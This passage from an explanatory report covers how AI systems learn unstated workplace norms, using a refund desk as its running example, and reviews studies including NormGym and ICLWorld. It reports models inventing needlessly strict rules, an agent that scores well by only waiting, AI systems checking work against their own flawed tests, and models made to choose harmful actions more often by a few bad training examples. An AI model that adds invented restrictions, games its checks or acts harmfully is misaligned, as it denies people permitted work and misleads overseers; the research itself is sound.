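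The result about harmful choices held up better. With documents and good examples, Qwen2.5-32B made harmful choices 6% of the time. Replacing 2% of the examples with bad ones raised the rate to 31%, compared with 65% without the documents. The documents therefore prevented roughly half the harmful choices, whereas in the charter test they made little difference once the contrary examples were added. When 20% of the examples were bad, the model returned to about its starting rate. Qwen3-32B was more resistant and didn't return to its starting rate until 80% were bad.

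One likely reason for the difference is the models' earlier training. Any language model has been trained on a lot of text about why leaking secrets or endangering people is wrong, so documents on that subject build on what it has already learned, but the charter's tie-breaks were arbitrary and new. The contrary examples were also closer to the test in the charter experiment, which used the same kind of assignment for training and testing. In the other experiment, the bad examples were short conversations, and the test was a long task with tools.

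OpenAI had already published a negative result in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). The company trained a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that make good choices in fictional scenarios. This improved the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios. But after the model had also trained on maths, coding and other reasoning problems, it behaved no better in agent tests, on average, than a model that had skipped the documents or one trained on documents about AIs that make bad choices.

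OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so no later examples showed the model how to apply what the documents described. Li and colleagues likewise found that documents alone did far less than documents followed by examples. But Kutasov and colleagues saw a large effect from documents and stories followed by only generic fine-tuning, so the lack of examples can't be the whole explanation. Their documents covered Anthropic's constitution in depth, while OpenAI's were limited to fictional scenarios. The reinforcement learning also differed, since Anthropic's rewarded harmless behaviour and OpenAI's rewarded correct answers.

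No study has established which of these differences matters most. Baines and colleagues trained most of their models only once per condition, so some of their figures could change if the training were repeated. Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's own data and training methods, and warn that other organisations may get different results. For now, it seems reasonable to use documents to clarify ambiguous examples, but not to expect documents to override examples that contradict them.

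### A written guide for the refund desk

The travel company can put a page of rules in the prompt instead of using millions of words of documents. Cook and colleagues found that putting rules in the prompt was more reliable than training on instructions. Each important rule should come with its reason and an example that would have turned out differently without the rule.

| Rule | Reason | Example to include |
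|---|---|---|
| Deduct £30 from refunds, except when the customer cancels because of a death in the family | The company doesn't want to charge people for a loss | The customer whose brother has died |
| Refund only the card that paid, however good the explanation | A thief who can read a customer's email would ask for another account | The customer who asks for her sister's account |
| Tell nobody but the customer whether the customer travelled | The person asking could use the answer to control or harm the customer | The husband who asks about Friday's flight |

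The reasons given must be the real ones, because the learner will use them to decide new cases. Suppose the rule about cards actually comes from the company's contract with its payment provider, and the contract allows a bank transfer when a card has expired. A learner told only that the rule guards against thieves would refuse the transfer, perhaps leaving an honest customer without her money. Agents may not know why a rule exists, so the company should ask whoever made it, and leave the reason out if nobody knows.

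If the company also fine-tunes a model on past replies, it should first search them for any that contradict the guide. A model could do most of the searching. Some contradictions will be mistakes, which the company can correct or remove, and others will be exceptions that belong in the guide. Even a handful in an archive of thousands is worth finding, because those could be the only replies that deal with the rule they contradict.

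Reasons can also help with cases people didn't consider when writing the guide. The reason for keeping travel private applies equally to an employer, a journalist or a software agent that can't show it is acting for the customer. But this only works if the guide already includes privacy.

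## Testing whether the unstated norms were learned

By now the travel company may have given its learner five well-chosen emails, some near misses and a page of rules, but it still doesn't know what the learner took from them. To find out, it needs test emails that a learner with the wrong norm would handle visibly differently from one with the right norm. A random batch won't reveal much, because hardly any of the emails will involve an exception.

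### A test for the refund desk

The company should start by listing the wrong rules that still fit everything the learner has seen. It did this once to choose its examples, but even the better examples still fit some wrong rules, such as a norm of secrecy that applies only to husbands.

Each test email should bring the desk's norm into conflict with at least one rival and make the norm harder to follow than to break. The customer might have a good reason for wanting something the norm forbids, or the right reply might take more work. If the customer doesn't care where the money goes, a learner with no rule about accounts will probably refund the original card anyway and pass the test.

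| Test email | Reply that follows the desk's norms | Rival norm that leads to a different reply |
|---|---|---|
| A customer needs the money tonight and asks for it in her own second account | Refunds the card that paid | Customers can use any account they own |
| An employer can't pay an employee's expenses until the desk confirms that she flew | Declines to say | The desk keeps travel secret only from husbands |
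| A long email about luggage mentions in its last line that the customer is cancelling because her father has died | Waives the fee | The waiver is only for brothers and sisters |
| A customer cancels because her house has burned down | Sends sympathy; deducts the fee | Anything worse than an injury earns a waiver |
| A customer asks six questions about a cancelled cruise | Answers all six | Replies have at most four sentences |

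The last email tests whether the learner has inferred a rule the desk doesn't have. Two agents should answer all of these emails before the learner does, because the company may be wrong about its own norms. The company also has to deliberately include rare cases, such as bereavements.

The company can't directly test whether a model has learned norms that nobody has thought of, but it can get some idea by using held-out rules, which apply to the task but which it deliberately leaves out of the training examples. This takes little work with a model that learns from its prompt. The company removes every trace of one rule from the prompt, runs the emails that call for it, then puts the rule back and moves on to the next. A model may work out a widely shared norm such as privacy, but for a local one such as the £30 fee, the best result is that it asks. The pass rate probably overstates how well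 the model handles norms the company hasn't thought of, because a model is more likely to guess a norm that also occurred to the company.

Finally, the company should score the learner's behavior separately from its description of the rule, because models sometimes describe rules that they don't follow. The company should ask about the rule in a separate copy of the conversation so that the question doesn't act as a hint.

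| | Learner states the right rule | Learner states a wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Learner replies correctly | Try harder emails | Find an email where the wrong rule leads to a wrong reply |
| Learner replies wrongly | It missed that the rule applied; add examples where the sign is easy to miss | Add or replace examples, or ask the expert |

The model that set up the learner shouldn't be the only one writing the tests. Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ^τ-Bench*, had AI systems build customer-service agents from a business's handbooks, chat transcripts and spreadsheets. In some tasks, a simulated client also knew requirements that appeared nowhere in the records. Agents built by the best system, Claude Opus 5, passed 23.9% of the test conversations, while agents that experts specified passed 82.2%. Tight budgets and faulty software explain some of the gap. But the AI systems also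 checked their work against tests they had written themselves, which missed the same things the work did.

### Learning a café's rules from scratch

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with most of these features. A model controls a newcomer in a simulated café, a grid with six to ten characters, each with their own errands. A hidden norm applies to everyone. Zhao and colleagues had tested familiar norms, which a model could already know, but the 50 norms in NormGym are arbitrary, so the model has to learn them on the spot.

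| Kind of norm | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | Everyone moves only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue goes one step to the right, then straight back from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom and blue by the right |

The newcomer is physically able to break the norm, but when it does, a red cross appears on it for one step and it loses 20 points, twice what it earns for reaching a goal. It can also see crosses on other characters, and at least one of them ignores the norm so that the newcomer has crosses to observe. The learning phase lasts 200 steps, and at each step the model writes down its current hypothesis about the norm.

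The researchers then freeze that belief and start new episodes, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar place such as a bank or library. In each episode, the newcomer has to reach one spot and then leave. They arrange the starting points and goals so that taking the shortest route always breaks the norm. An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without ever breaking the norm.

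| | Goals reached in the café | Joint success in the café | Joint success in a new place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the norm in its instructions | 99.7% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| A route planner that ignores the norm | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best human result for each norm | 100% | 88.0% | 88.0% |

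GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when given the norm, so its main difficulty was learning the norm rather than following it. Performance dropped only slightly in new places, which suggests that what the models did learn was mostly about the norm rather than the café's layout.

The human figure uses only the best result for each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, so about four people tried each one. This shows that the norms were learnable, as the researchers intended, but not how an average person would do. If each person had a 41% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed about 88% of the time. The models had one attempt at learning each norm, so we can't tell from the table whether people are better at this than Claude Opus 5.

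Joint success was a sensible measure. The researchers also used trial and error to train a separate simple program for each norm. One type reached every goal in the café when violations and collisions carried no penalty. With penalties, it reached only 10.7% of its goals and spent more than half its steps waiting. In about a fifth of its episodes it did nothing but wait, which would have counted as good behaviour if only violations were scored. By that measure, a refund learner that passes every email to a supervisor would look equally well behaved.

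### Learning from other people's behaviour

The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after they saw someone else break the norm, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that characters had to stay at least a certain distance from anyone in a different group. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other characters make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule, none of which got a red cross. Any one of those moves was enough to refute the belief, but the model dropped it only when it was penalized itself.

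The test's design may have contributed to this pattern. The model's memory covered the last ten steps, plus up to five older steps with penalties. It recorded in words whether the newcomer had received a penalty, while the crosses on other characters appeared in the picture. Still, most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on that and their own mistakes.

This is a problem for teaching by demonstration, since a demonstration shows someone else complying. It also suggests that a learner at the refund desk could read hundreds of good replies that contradict one of its beliefs and still hold that belief. The company could ask the learner to state its rules and then search the archive for replies that break them. A model can do this as a separate task, even if it wouldn't do so unprompted while answering emails.

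The models' beliefs improved mostly in the first 50 steps and barely after that, even though the models kept breaking norms and receiving penalties. Of the rules Claude Opus 5 had written down by the end, 43% had no basis in the real norm, and another 29% just repeated the task instructions. In one case it described a bent queue correctly but then invented an exit route and some areas to keep out of. A refund learner with invented rules like these could pass every test of the desk's real norms and still be needlessly strict, so the test needs emails like the one with six questions.

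Training didn't help much. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the 17 held-out ones. The best version practised both choosing permitted moves and judging whether other characters' moves broke the norm. It got much better at these exercises, even for held-out norms, and its accuracy at judging moves rose from 53% to 84%. But in the full test, its joint success rose only from 0% to 13.7% (7 of 51 episodes), and it still learned almost nothing from watching others. A larger model might gain more. For the refund desk, this is a reason to test a learner on whole emails, because one that scores well on questions about the rules may still handle emails poorly.

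### Habits that nobody enforces

A learner can also copy behavior that has nothing to do with the norm. NormGym tested for this by giving all the other characters a harmless habit, such as always pausing after a move. Of eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly without the habit, it still did perfectly on six and did worse on two, both about forbidden doors. In one of those two, it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and giving way.

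Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, got a much worse result. Their newcomer, a small Gemma model, discusses exam questions with two other agents, who share their reasoning only if its messages follow a hidden norm. A message that breaks the norm gets the answer "No response." The 48 norms include adding a star symbol and writing "drendal" instead of "and".

The newcomer seldom learned the norm when it had only a memory of its last ten discussions to work from. Using a version of Claude Sonnet made little difference. It did much better when another model rewrote its messages to match the other agents' messages. The researchers then gave the other agents individual habits that nobody enforced. The better a system followed the norm, the more of these habits it tended to copy. One system correctly worked out that messages needed a lightning-bolt symbol, but decided that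 they also needed a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish".

Next, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying a habit would use up much of the limit. Preschool children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside for them, but most of the systems kept copying and ran out of room. The strongest rewriting model, Gemma 4 31B, lost more than half of both its accuracy and its compliance with the norm.

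GPT-5.6 Sol is much stronger than the models that did the rewriting, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. The feedback was also clearer in NormGym, where a red cross shows who broke the norm and when. A model can't tell from "No response" what was wrong with the message. Most of the refund desk's feedback is closer to "No response", since an unhappy customer may simply never book again.

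### The same task under different rules

A learner can pass a test without learning anything from the examples if the right reply is what it would have written anyway. In ICLWorld, Liu and colleagues guarded against this by giving each of 160 tasks three versions. The versions share a goal and starting point, but each demonstration follows a different rule. In one task, the agent rewrites three notification drafts. The first rule is to make the first letter lower case and the rest upper case, the second is to do the opposite, and the third is to capitalise every word. An agent that always follows its own habit can succeed in at most one version.

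They also ran some of the tasks with no rule at all. Success on computer tasks fell to 8% or less, and the few successes were lucky. In one task, three models merging conflicting records kept the newer values, as the rule happened to require.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 75.7% of the computer tasks in one version and 48.6% in each of the other two, but on only 37.8% in all three. Some drop is inevitable when success is required in every version, but the models also followed rules more readily when the rules matched their usual behaviour. In the number puzzle 2048, they were far better at following a rule to maximise the score than a rule to keep the largest tile in a corner.

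The refund desk can run the same check with three prompts: one with no examples, one with the desk's own examples, and one with examples from an imaginary company that waives the fee after injuries and refunds any account the customer owns. If the learner's reply to a test email is the same with all three, it came from the model's prior. That may be fine for privacy, but if the learner waives the fee for injuries whichever examples it is given, the desk's examples aren't working.

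The programs that scored ICLWorld checked the final state of the files and records. The refund desk should do the same, because a reply can promise a refund to the original card when the payment went elsewhere.

### Turning failed tests into questions

A failed test shows that something is missing, but often not how much. Suppose the learner charges a customer whose grandmother has died, and the agent says the desk would have waived the fee. The failure shows that nobody has told the learner what counts as family, so adding that one email to the examples may not be enough.

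After settling the case of grandparents, the company could list the possible norms by ordering the doubtful cases from closest to most distant: aunts and uncles, nieces and nephews, cousins, in-laws, former spouses, close friends, pets. If the waiver has a single cutoff in this order, there are eight possible cutoffs, including before the first case and after the last. The company should ask about the middle of the list first.

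| The customer has lost | The agent's answer | Possible norms left |
|---|---|---|
| A brother-in-law | Deducts the fee | 4 |
| A niece | Waives the fee | 2 |
| A cousin | Deducts the fee | 1 |

It takes three questions to find that the waiver stops after nieces and nephews, while working through the list in order could have taken seven. Each answer halves the number of possible norms, so ten questions can be enough for about 1,000 candidates and twenty for about a million. No method can guarantee a result with fewer yes-or-no questions, because identifying one of *N* candidates takes at least log₂ *N* questions in the worst case.

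*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) studies this strategy for lists that have no natural order, where the learner asks whichever question splits the remaining candidates most evenly. An even split isn't always available. Suppose one of eight payment methods calls for a different refund procedure, and the company doesn't know which. Each email involves only one payment method, so asking the agent how to handle individual emails could take seven questions. The company could instead ask whether the exception is among the first four methods, but this works only if the agent can state the rule, whereas agents can answer emails even when the rule is tacit.

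Comparing every candidate on every email would be slow when the list is long. Query by committee, which *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011) traces to work by Seung and colleagues in 1992, avoids this. In the basic version, described in *Structural query-by-committee* (2018), the learner picks a case at random, picks two random candidates from those that fit the answers so far, and asks about the case only if the two disagree. The 2011 paper explains that this tends to select cases that divide the candidates into groups of similar size.

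The refund desk could give several copies of a model one rival norm each, have them all answer the same few hundred emails, and show the agent the emails on which they disagree. It should compare what the replies do about the fee, the account and the customer's privacy, because the wording will nearly always differ. *Structural query-by-committee* warns of this problem: when answers have many parts, candidates keep disagreeing over minor details, which leads to too many questions. Its solution is to make a question more likely when the candidates differ on a larger share of the parts.

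Language models can also write the questions. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a model plays Twenty Questions about animals by keeping a list of possible answers and proposing up to 15 questions that would each split the list roughly in half. The program then asks the one it estimates to be most informative. Models may not ask questions unless they are set up to. The AI systems that Shi and colleagues tested rarely asked their client anything, even when one question would have revealed a missing requirement.

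Halving discards the true norm if an expert answers even one question wrongly. If an agent answers wrongly 10% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in three questions is about 27%. Nowak considers repeating each question and taking the majority answer. With three independent answers to each question, the chance that at least one majority answer is wrong falls to about 8%. An agent who hears the same question three times will repeat the first answer, so the company should ask three agents. Nowak's better method keeps every candidate on the list and lowers the weight of those that an answer contradicts, so a norm can recover from one wrong answer.

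### When the true norm isn't on the list

All of this assumes that the true norm is one of the candidates. Suppose the agents waive the fee only if the death happened after the customer booked. If everyone pictured a recent death when answering the three questions, the answers would still lead to "up to nieces and nephews". The learner would then waive the fee for a customer whose father died a year before she booked, though the agents would charge her.

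The procedure gives the company no sign of this. Each answer rules out half of the remaining candidate norms, so one is always left at the end, whether or not it is right. None of the eight candidates mentioned dates, so they could not differ about them, and asking more questions chosen because the candidates differed wouldn't have helped.

Statisticians call a list like this misspecified. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) notes that updating on such a list gives a learner unreliable or biased beliefs. Choosing questions adaptively can add to the problem. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) points out that a large random sample comes to resemble the real mix of cases. An adaptive method instead picks whatever will narrow the learner's beliefs fastest, so the learner can become very confident without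 seeing the cases that would prove it wrong.

The company can protect itself by asking the agent for a reason after each answer and adding any new consideration to the list. Here, "She'd already booked when it happened" would have been enough. The company should also check the surviving norm against emails that nobody hand-picked, such as every bereavement email in last year's archive. One customer who paid the fee because her father had died before she booked would show the list was missing something.
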